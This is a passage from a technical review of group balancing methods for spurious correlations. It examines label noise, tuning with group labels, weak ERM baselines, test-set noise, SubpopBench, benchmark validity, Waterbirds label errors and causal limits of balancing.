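Balancing by group also depends on correct group labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyze what happens when each example's attribute label is wrong with probability $p$. They assume two equal classes, each with a minority group that makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the whole dataset. The share of examples that carry a given minority group's label is then

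$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right)$$

If 5% of the examples break the correlation, as in Waterbirds, then $\pi_0 = 0.025$. If 5% of the attribute labels are also wrong, both terms equal 0.02375, so half of the examples labeled as minority actually belong to the majority. After subsampling the labeled groups to equal size, each true minority group makes up only about 12.6% of the data instead of 25%. A low error rate has this large an effect because the majority is so much bigger that its mislabeled examples are as numerous as the correctly labeled minority examples.

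Stromberg and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the worst-group accuracy of both subsampling and loss upweighting falls smoothly to ERM's level as $p$ approaches 50%. The proof assumes a linear classifier with squared loss and groups that differ only in their means. Calculating the shares doesn't require those assumptions, so the mix would degrade in the same way with a deep network. The paper cites a study that found errors in up to 40% of human image labels, so error rates this high are realistic.

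Their alternative uses no attribute labels in training. They first fit a last layer to the imbalanced data with a very strong L1 penalty, so that it relies on the spurious features. They treat the examples it misclassifies as the minority groups and give them more weight when they fit the last layer again. According to the paper, this beats the best methods that use group labels on several public datasets once 5% of those labels are wrong. It still needs a small set with correct labels for tuning.

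## Whether the published comparisons were fair

Even methods that train without group labels, such as JTT, usually depend on them for tuning. The learning rate, the regularization and the stopping point often change worst-group accuracy more than the training method does. A comparison can therefore be misleading, even if every number in it is correct, when one method had better labels for tuning or a more thorough hyperparameter search.

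### Group labels in the validation set

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated model selection for their seven methods using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, instead of worst-group validation accuracy. They reported how far worst-group test accuracy fell, averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows the main results minus that drop.

| Method | Selected with group labels | Drop | Selected without group labels |
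|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 |
| RWY | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 |
| SUBY | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 |
| RWG | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 |
| SUBG | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |

ERM selected with group labels for the validation set did better than any method selected without them, including the three that had a group label for every training example. In this experiment, labeling the validation set therefore improved performance more than labeling the whole training set.

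The ranking also changed. SUBG lost the least and moved ahead of group DRO, which fits SUBG's low sensitivity to the stopping point and the penalty. JTT fell 3.5 points below ERM.

Liu and colleagues had already reported that JTT's worst-group accuracy depends on how it is tuned. It was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA when they tuned for worst-group validation accuracy, but 62.5% and 40.6% when they tuned for average accuracy. With the same change, Learning from Failure (LfF), a similar method that trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one, fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker L2 penalty and longer training, and upweighting some examples stops working under those conditions.

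Tuning doesn't require many labels. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the validation set (119 images), although it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. (The caption of their table places this drop on CelebA, but in the table itself it is on Waterbirds.) On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough for 82.2%. Those images include only about nine blond men, so each one changes that group's validation accuracy by 11 points. Even so crude a measure can distinguish good settings from bad ones when they differ by 40 points.

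Labeling a hundred images takes little work, but knowing which attribute to label is harder. A method that needs group labels only for tuning still requires someone to know this.

### The ERM baseline

Most papers present a new method's gain over ERM, so the size of the gain depends on how well the authors tuned ERM. ERM's reported scores on Waterbirds vary widely. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026), a short report with one training run per method, is at the low end. Kumar trains a network with ERM, blurs each training image, and treats the images whose predicted class changes as likely minority examples. The blur changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in the two minority groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrains with the inferred groups balanced.

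| Experiments | ERM | Best or proposed method | Gain over own ERM | Gain over ERM at 85.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group DRO experiments, 2019 | 63.7 | Group DRO, 91.4 | 27.7 | 5.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 72.6 | JTT, 86.7 | 14.1 | 1.2 |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 | 85.5 | SUBG, 89.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | 73.2 | SAGE, 89.5 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Kumar, 2026 | 57.3 | Inferred groups, 80.8 | 23.5 | −4.7 |

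The highest and lowest ERM scores differ by 28 points, which is more than most of the claimed gains. Both scores come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the choice of network can't explain the difference.

The last column sets too high a standard for the two papers from 2026. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to select the ERM model that scored 85.5%, but SAGE and Kumar's method are meant for people who have no group labels. The fair baseline for these two methods is an ERM model selected without group labels, which would probably score much lower. The standard is reasonable for group DRO and JTT, which were both tuned with group labels.

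The 85.5% was also not the result of one lucky setting. The five best ERM settings of the 50 that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried scored between 79.4% and 85.6% on Waterbirds, and between 75.4% and 80.8% on CelebA. In the 2019 experiments, the stopping point was also chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, but the ERM search covered only the L2 penalty and the number of epochs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size, which may account for much of the difference.

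The next table shows how the gains of group DRO and JTT over ERM changed when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. It leaves out CivilComments, where the papers defined the groups differently.

| Gain over ERM, in points | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, original experiments | 27.7 | 41.1 | 11.3 |
| Group DRO, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 1.6 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
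| JTT, Liu and colleagues | 14.1 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| JTT, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 0.1 | −4.1 | −0.1 |

On the two image datasets, both methods lost most of their advantage over ERM, mainly because ERM improved. Group DRO's gain on Waterbirds shrank by 26.1 points because ERM scored 21.8 points higher and group DRO scored 4.3 points lower. On MultiNLI, ERM scored between 66% and 68% in all three papers, and group DRO kept its lead. This makes that lead the best-supported advantage of a complex method in these experiments.

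A weak baseline matters less when a paper compares its methods under identical conditions. Kumar also balanced the true groups, using the same network, optimizer and number of epochs, and got 85.8%. Balancing the inferred groups therefore achieved 23.5 of the 28.5 points gained over ERM by balancing the true groups. This comparison is more informative than the gain over ERM alone, but it comes from one run on one dataset.

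### Noise in the test set

The reported differences are often smaller than the uncertainty from the test set. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $m$ examples from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 86% on that group has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points in each direction.

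The table gives the standard error for the smallest group in each dataset, assuming that SUBG's worst-group accuracy in the 2021 comparison is the accuracy on that group.

| Dataset | Smallest group, validation | Standard error | Smallest group, test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 133 | 2.7 | 642 | 1.2 |
| CelebA | 182 | 2.6 | 180 | 2.6 |
| MultiNLI | 613 | 1.9 | 886 | 1.6 |
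| CivilComments | 2,111 | 1.0 | 6,455 | 0.6 |

The standard deviations in most papers don't include the uncertainty from testing on so few photographs. They measure how much the score varies between training runs with different random seeds, and every run is tested on the same photographs. Luo and colleagues, for example, report 85.7 ± 0.3% for SAGE on CelebA. With only 180 blond men in the test set, 0.3 points is about half a photograph, and the uncertainty from the small sample is several times larger.

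Testing both methods on the same photographs makes the comparison less noisy, because they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. The remaining noise depends on how many photographs only one method gets right. Group DRO beat SUBG on CelebA by 1.3 points, which amounts to two or three of the 180 blond men in the test set. If the two models disagreed about 20 of those men, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points. Researchers could calculate it exactly if papers published predictions for each test image.

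This noise is much too small to explain the large differences, such as Group DRO's 9.1-point lead over SUBG on MultiNLI or the gap between untuned ERM and any balanced method on CelebA. But CelebA results are too noisy to rank methods that score between 84% and 89%, as most of the better ones do.

Small validation groups cause a separate problem. When many settings are compared by accuracy on only 133 or 182 images, which one comes out best depends partly on luck. A good method can then look worse because the wrong settings were chosen for it, though its test score isn't inflated, since that comes from different images.

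### Equal trials and equal compute

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues avoided several of these problems by running every method themselves with the same number of random settings. But the methods used different amounts of computation. The maximum number of epochs on each dataset was the same for all methods, so the differences in time per epoch carry over to the whole search. The search for group DRO took about eight times as long as the search for SUBG, and the one for JTT about fifteen times as long. In the time group DRO took for 50 settings, they could have run SUBG with about 390.

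This favors the slower methods, so it works against the paper's conclusion. The effect is probably small on the image datasets, where SUBG has only 105 possible settings.

Other choices favored balancing, such as the thin coverage of JTT's search space and the lack of group adjustments in group DRO. Group DRO's fixed step size of $\eta_q = 0.1$ may also matter, because it moves the group weights ten times as fast as in the earlier worked example. The best group DRO run on Waterbirds used batches of only four images, so a single image with a loss of 3 can multiply its group's weight by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ in one step, before rescaling. These abrupt changes in the weights might be one reason group DRO had the largest standard deviation of any method on Waterbirds. The published results don't show whether a smaller step would have raised its score.

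### SubpopBench

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran a larger comparison with a benchmark called SubpopBench. They tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. The benchmark includes the four datasets used so far, four more image datasets, three collections of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random settings, then trained again with the best setting, using three random seeds.

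They describe the possible problems in a dataset by splitting the probability of a class into three factors. If an input $x$ consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and testing. The other two can change, which leads to four types of shift. With a spurious correlation, the attribute is informative about the class in training but not in testing. With attribute imbalance, some attribute values are rare in training, and with class imbalance, some classes are rare. With attribute generalization, the test set contains attribute values that never appear in training.

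Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the normalized mutual information between attribute and class, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Their formula gives 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI when applied to the training counts. They list attribute imbalance as the only shift in MultiNLI, so by their definition it isn't a spurious-correlation dataset.

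Their main results are for the setting where no group labels are available for training or model selection. Methods that normally use groups, such as group DRO, use classes instead in this setting. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods. CRT (classifier retraining) trains a network in the ordinary way and then refits the last layer with balanced classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert (X-rays) | Average of 12 datasets |
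|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Loss upweighting by class | 71.9 | 69.6 | 73.7 | 63.6 |
| Class upsampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO, applied to classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| CRT | 76.3 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 66.1 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

Class upsampling came within 0.2 points of group DRO, and JTT hardly improved on ERM. Both results agree with the 2021 comparison, even though the datasets, the search and the selection criterion were different. This is good evidence that the earlier findings weren't specific to one research group's setup.

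The gains behind these averages are uneven. CelebA and CheXpert account for 92% of class upsampling's total gain over ERM, and on several of the other datasets class upsampling was slightly worse than ERM. DFR's lead also depends on Waterbirds, without which its average is only 0.4 points above that of class upsampling. DFR probably scores high on Waterbirds because that dataset's validation set is balanced.

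SubpopBench leaves open how well SUBG and SUBY perform, because neither is among its 20 algorithms. It tests balancing by upsampling, by loss weights and in the last layer, but not by discarding data before training.

Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the network benefits from balancing. They trained the feature extractor and the last layer separately, each with or without balancing, and averaged the results over the datasets in which each type of shift was dominant.

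| Change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlations | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with the other two types of shift. This supports the finding that ordinary training (ERM) often learns good enough features and then weights them badly. Yang and colleagues take the 1.1-point gain under attribute imbalance as evidence that ERM features aren't always sufficient. That evidence is weak because the gain is small compared with the variation between runs on many of the datasets. With twelve datasets and four types of shift, each average also covers only a few datasets.

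Their results also show that the choice of metric can be unfair. Across models, higher worst-group accuracy went together with lower worst-case precision, which is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, for the class where that share is lowest. In CelebA, for example, a classifier that is right for 86% of the test images in every group would correctly label about 2,290 people as blond. It would also label about 2,420 others as blond, because people who aren't blond are so much more common, so fewer than half of its "blond" predictions would be correct. For a task such as medical screening, such low precision could matter more than a few points of worst-group accuracy.

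### Selecting models by worst-class accuracy

Average accuracy is an especially poor criterion for choosing a model when group labels are unavailable. Yang and colleagues used it and several other criteria to decide when to stop training on six datasets. For each criterion, they measured how far worst-group accuracy fell below its value at the best possible stopping point.

| Criterion | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert |
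|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Highest worst-class F1 score | 5.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Selecting models by overall accuracy lost 15 points, similar to the drops that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found. Selecting them by worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, lost less than two. Much of the apparent need for group labels in model selection therefore comes from comparing them with a bad alternative. The losses varied a lot between models, though, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points on CelebA.

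The criterion can work only if a class's accuracy is related to accuracy on its small group. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so errors on that group directly lower the class's accuracy. In CelebA, men make up 6% of the blond people in the validation set. If accuracy on blond men rises from 50% to 80% and nothing else changes, accuracy on the blond class rises by only 1.8 points. Worst-class accuracy is still useful there because a model that predicts "blond" too rarely misclassifies blond women as well as blond men.

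In MultiNLI, pairs with negation are 3% of the neutral class, and there is no class imbalance for the criterion to detect. The criterion would probably be much less useful on MultiNLI, which wasn't among the six datasets.

LaBonte and colleagues chose the same balancing methods and class ratios using worst-class accuracy as they did using worst-group accuracy. When they used the bias-unsupervised score, which also requires no group labels, they made a different choice on Waterbirds and lost 1.2 points. They kept the other training settings fixed, so their result doesn't show that worst-class accuracy can also be used to find a good learning rate or penalty.

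### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers don't always rerun the methods they compare with. One example is the September 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues on SAGE, which clusters the training images, generates synthetic images for the rare clusters, and refits the last layer on a balanced synthetic set. Luo and colleagues took nearly all of their competitors' scores from earlier papers. They ran ERM themselves with the training settings from the 2019 group DRO paper, and they didn't include SUBG, RWG or any class-balancing method.

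This probably doesn't change the verdict on CelebA, but it exaggerates the gain. SAGE scored 85.7% and ERM 44.6%, a difference of 41.1 points. Class upsampling, which also needs no group labels, reached 74.1% in SubpopBench. SAGE's gain over that would be 11.6 points, which is still substantial.

Copied scores can also be mismatched. For JTT without group labels, Luo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 40.6% and an average accuracy of 88.0% on CelebA. The 40.6% comes from the model that Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy, but the 88.0% comes from the one they tuned for worst-group accuracy. The LfF row has the same problem, so each row apparently combines the results of two different models.

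Rerunning a competing method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Luo and colleagues also ran DFR on CelebA and got 62.8%, compared with the published 88.3% in their main table. They explain that they used a single balanced sample and left out the L1 penalty, both of which weaken DFR. Their synthetic data gave 82.6%, which is almost 20 points higher than real balanced data in the same experiment but 5.7 points lower than the published DFR score.

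In the same experiment, varying the number of synthetic images per cluster changed worst-group accuracy by 3 to 11 points, depending on the dataset. Users would have to choose this number without group labels.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also relies on published scores for its main comparison, with each competitor evaluated under its original protocol. The method divides the training data into two environments according to how clearly the network separates each example from the other class, then trains for features that work in both. It uses no group labels for training, but it uses them in the validation set to refit the last layer, tune the penalty and select the final model. The reported average worst-group accuracy is 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best competitor with the same access to group labels. Since reported scores for ERM on Waterbirds vary by 28 points between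 papers, a lead of 3.1 points over published scores is weak evidence that the method is better.

ProME improves on the usual model selection in one way, by refitting the last layer of each saved version of the network before choosing among them. Choosing first can discard a network that has good features but a bad last layer. Wang and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with matched settings, which are better evidence about the individual parts of their method than the main comparison is about the method as a whole.

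In 2025, Mussard and colleagues reran all seven methods from the 2021 comparison rather than copying their scores. A few papers aren't enough to show how common either practice is, but copying has a long history in this field, and it carries old results into new papers. The group DRO scores that Liu and colleagues list for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in 2021 are identical to those from 2019, and the first paper on DFR used them again in 2022. When Liu and colleagues reported that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, they had measured the ERM scores themselves but had apparently copied most of the group DRO scores.

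## When balancing fails and what the benchmarks can show

SUBG reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after training on 224 images. Because of results like this, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues end their paper by asking whether the benchmarks represent a real problem and, if so, whether methods can improve on simple balancing. They argue that if so little data is enough, either the tasks are too easy or reweighting makes poor use of the remaining data.

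For Waterbirds, the first explanation seems closer to the truth. Since most of the useful features come from pretraining, the network only has to learn which of them to use from the 224 images. That is a real problem, but narrower than learning good features from biased data. MultiNLI is different, since group DRO beats balancing there by more than eight points.

### How far the benchmarks disagree

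Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined whether the same methods do best on different benchmarks. They took the published worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench and correlated the methods' scores between pairs of datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in six kinds of setting, were negatively correlated. DFR, for example, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

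Chance might explain the disagreement. In the paper's own runs, three of the scores on NICO++ are 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, all multiples of 1/45, which would fit a worst group of 15 test images and an average over three runs. The standard error for 15 images is about 12 points, so a few images could change the ranking. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the disagreement, because the standard deviation across methods was about six points on both datasets.

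### Three conditions for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a benchmark. First, ERM must do worse on some groups than on others, which they measure by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups. Second, the benchmark must separate the methods, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. Third, the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty, a property they call convergent validity.

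The third condition needs a measure of difficulty. Mutual information between class and attribute is not enough, because it stays the same if random noise replaces every background in Waterbirds, although the background is then useless to a classifier. Bell and colleagues instead compare two versions of the same network on the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

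$X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and labels of that group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with loss upweighting by group. The reported values are too small to be sums over hundreds of images, so they are probably averages. If so, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that upweighting multiplies the probability of the correct label by about 3.7.

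In tests on altered images, $K$ rose when the correlation became stronger or when noise covered the bird, and fell when noise covered the background. $K$ became unreliable when many attribute labels were wrong.

To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plot each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. The table gives the slope, which is how much the correlation between methods' scores falls per unit of $K$. They also built two datasets as checks, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants. Citybirds puts the birds from Waterbirds on urban and rural backgrounds. In Animals vs. Plants, the spurious attribute is the continent, which is very hard to recognize from the image.

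| Dataset | $K$ | Spread of ERM across groups | Spread across methods | Slope | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | Loss upweighting |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Class-balanced loss |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Group DRO |
| Colored digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
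| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Upsampling |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | Group DRO |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | Group DRO |

(LISA trains on blends of two examples.) Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, which tests whether classifiers depend on the background, fails all three conditions, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. They also write in their discussion that MultiNLI "does not satisfy our three desiderata", which is consistent with their results only if they mean that it fails at least one of the three.

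The verdict on MultiNLI is weaker than it looks, because its slope must depend on comparisons with image datasets. CivilComments is the only other text dataset in the table, and Bell and colleagues note elsewhere that values of $K$ from ResNet and BERT aren't comparable. They leave CivilComments out of a later test for that reason. Waterbirds, by contrast, benefits from its comparison with Citybirds. Citybirds is nearly a copy of Waterbirds and has the same $K$, and a close match at distance zero makes the slope steeper for both.

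$K$ is also somewhat circular, because it measures how much one form of balancing improves on ERM. If balancing doesn't help on a dataset, $K$ is low whatever the reason. Replacing upweighting with group DRO gave almost the same values, but group DRO also works by weighting groups. It may be more accurate to read $K$ as the benefit of weighting groups than as the difficulty caused by a spurious correlation.

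CRT, loss upweighting, upsampling and group DRO combined high median accuracy with low variability across the benchmarks. Three of these four balance the data in some way. Many other methods did well only on particular datasets.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with choosing group DRO, which has the best average over all benchmarks, and with choosing upsampling, which has the best average over the valid ones.

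Choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, but on one of the five it tied with always using upsampling, because both rules led to the same method. Averaged over the eight datasets, always using upsampling did better, beating group DRO by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for choosing by the closest benchmark. The difference between the two rules comes mainly from MetaShift, which has pictures of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. On that dataset, choosing by the closest benchmark meant using LISA, which scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for upsampling.

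These differences are too small and too few to establish either rule, but they suggest that someone with group labels loses little by starting with upsampling. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels, so the advice can't help anyone without them.

Bell and colleagues also found a low $K$ for Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, where image classifiers do worse on photographs from outside Western countries. Methods developed for spurious correlations may therefore do little for that problem, although it is the sort of unfairness that researchers hope to fix. Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because it treats gender as a binary attribute that annotators can assign from a photograph.

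### Label errors in Waterbirds

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported two faults in Waterbirds. Some background photographs already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. Some landbird species were mislabeled as waterbirds, which the paper attributes to similar species names.

Other papers point to likely species. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) lists 36 "seabirds" from the same photo collection, including the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee, which all live on land. Liu and colleagues don't include meadowlarks, pewees or towhees in their list of waterbirds. In October 2026, the class table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marked the Eastern Towhee as a water species.

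The collection has about 60 photographs per species, so three mislabeled species would make up about 7% of the images labeled "waterbird". About 4 of the 56 training images labeled as waterbirds on land would then show landbirds, as would about 43 of the 642 test images in that group. A classifier that told waterbirds from landbirds perfectly would score only about 93% on the group, close to the best published results. A network could score higher by learning to label meadowlarks as waterbirds, because the errors affect whole species.

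Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed the images with extra birds, corrected the labels, and got a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% with ERM, compared with the 60% Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The corrections probably don't explain most of that difference, since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on the uncorrected data by tuning ERM. Group DRO scored 89.3% on the corrected data, slightly below its best score on the original. The errors are mainly a reason not to give much weight to small differences around 90%.

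### How balancing can leave a dependence or create one

Even on a perfectly labeled dataset, making the groups equal doesn't always make a classifier ignore the attribute. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use causal diagrams to explain when it does. An arrow means that one variable influences another. A task like Waterbirds has this structure:

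$$x_{\text{core}} \leftarrow y \leftarrow u \rightarrow a \rightarrow x_{\text{spu}}$$

The class $y$ determines the core features of the image, the attribute $a$ determines the background, and an unobserved factor $u$ links $y$ and $a$. Balancing gives each example the weight $\frac{P(y)P(a)}{P(y,a)}$, or discards examples to achieve the same effect. This makes $y$ and $a$ independent but leaves the distribution of images within each group unchanged. This is enough here because the bird and the background are connected only through $u$.

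Suppose a second attribute, such as the photograph's brightness, is also correlated with the class. Balancing by background doesn't make brightness independent of the class, so the classifier can rely on brightness instead. Schrouff and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to label handwritten digits as small or large. The first attribute was the color of a noisy patch, and the second was the position of a green cross. All scores below are for test data without spurious correlations.

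| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Color correlated with class | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced by class and color | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, with a second correlated attribute | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, with color depending on class and attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the patch has one color if the class and the attribute are both 0, and the other color otherwise. Even when all four groups are the same size, a classifier that uses only the color classifies 75% of the training images correctly. Equal group sizes make the attribute independent of the class, but the patch color still correlates with the class.

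Balancing can also create a dependence that wasn't there before. This happens when the core features cause the label, which reverses one arrow:

$$x_{\text{core}} \rightarrow y \leftarrow u \rightarrow a \rightarrow x_{\text{spu}}$$

Suppose the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful. In every section of the website, half of the reviews are detailed. One section has more generous voters, and its reviews have a distinctive format, which is the spurious attribute. In that section, 90% of the detailed reviews and 40% of the others get a helpful vote. In the rest of the website, 60% of the detailed reviews and 10% of the others do.

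In the generous section, 65% of reviews are helpful, compared with 35% elsewhere. Balancing makes both shares 50%. But in the generous section, 69% of helpful reviews are detailed, compared with only 14% of unhelpful ones, so balancing lowers the share of detailed reviews there to about 42%. Elsewhere, that share rises to about 58%. Detail was independent of section before balancing but is correlated with it afterward.

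A classifier can also still gain from using the format. Among detailed reviews in the balanced data, 83% are helpful in the generous section and 74% elsewhere, a gap of 9 points compared with 30 originally.

This matters most when someone combines balancing with another remedy, such as the common one of penalizing predictions that depend on the attribute. On the original reviews, a classifier that uses only the level of detail avoids the penalty. After balancing, the same classifier incurs it, so the penalty pushes the classifier away from the core feature. Schrouff and colleagues saw this problem on Amazon reviews with an artificial attribute, where moderate penalties made a model trained on balanced data less stable when the strength of the correlation changed.

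Balancing alone still helped on those reviews. Compared with balancing only the classes, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% and average accuracy from 55.8% to 58.3% on data without the correlation. Both averages are close to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much balancing reduces average accuracy in such tasks.

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing gives the best possible classifier across all strengths of the correlation if two conditions hold in the original data:

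$$x_{\text{other}} \perp (y,\, x_{\text{core}}) \mid a \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{\text{core}} \perp a \mid y$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $x_{\text{other}}$ is everything in the input except the core features. The first condition fails in the last two rows of the table, and the second fails for the reviews. The theorem assumes enough data and a model that learns the best predictor for that data, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee success with 224 images.

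Waterbirds meets both conditions almost by construction, because its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds they chose based only on the bird's class. It is therefore close to the best case for balancing, and good results on it may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

The results on CelebA are less favorable. With a balanced training sample of 4,096 images, Schrouff and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of VGG, an older image network, from 31.4% to 67.4%, and pretraining raised it to 72.6%. Average accuracy was 87.4%, so a large gap remained. They suspect that another attribute correlated with hair color causes the gap. Blond hair could also be harder to recognize in some groups, which balancing can't fix.

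### Many attributes

Balancing can be extended to a second attribute, but each added binary attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten binary attributes and two classes make $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ groups. A dataset the size of CelebA would average about 79 images per group, and some groups would be smaller because real attributes are rarely split evenly.

Suppose each attribute is present in 10% of the images, independently of the others and of the class, and the classes are equal in size. The largest group in each class has about 28,000 images. A group with four of the attributes has about four images, and a group with six has 0.05 on average. We expect about 1,070 of the 2,048 groups to be empty. The smallest group then has no images, so SUBG discards the entire dataset.

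Ignoring the empty groups doesn't solve this. If the smallest remaining group has one image, SUBG keeps fewer than a thousand of the 162,770 images. Upsampling keeps them all, but it shows the model the single image in a tiny group as often as all 28,000 images in a large group combined, which makes the model more likely to memorize that image. The attributes may also still depend on the class after balancing, because some combinations are missing.

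Real datasets have this problem. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines seven attributes in CelebA that may be spurious for hair color, including heavy makeup, lipstick, a beard and age. Together with hair color they make 256 groups, and some, such as young women with beards, must be nearly or completely empty. The paper analyzes the attributes one at a time, which avoids empty groups but can't show how the attributes interact. Some newer benchmarks contain several shortcuts by design. One is UrbanCars, which *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) uses.

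Crossing every combination of the eight identities in CivilComments with toxicity would give 512 groups. The coarse version has a single attribute, which records whether a comment mentions any identity. Balancing it makes toxicity equally common in comments with and without an identity, but not for each identity. Mentions of one religion could still predict toxicity while mentions of another predict its absence.

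A less demanding approach makes the class independent of each attribute separately. With ten binary attributes and two classes, this requires ten constraints instead of 2,048 equal groups. It works even when some combinations have no examples, as long as suitable weights exist, but it does not remove shortcuts that depend on a combination of attributes.

### Attributes nobody has named

An attribute that nobody has named cannot be balanced directly. Someone, or some algorithm, first has to divide the examples into groups.

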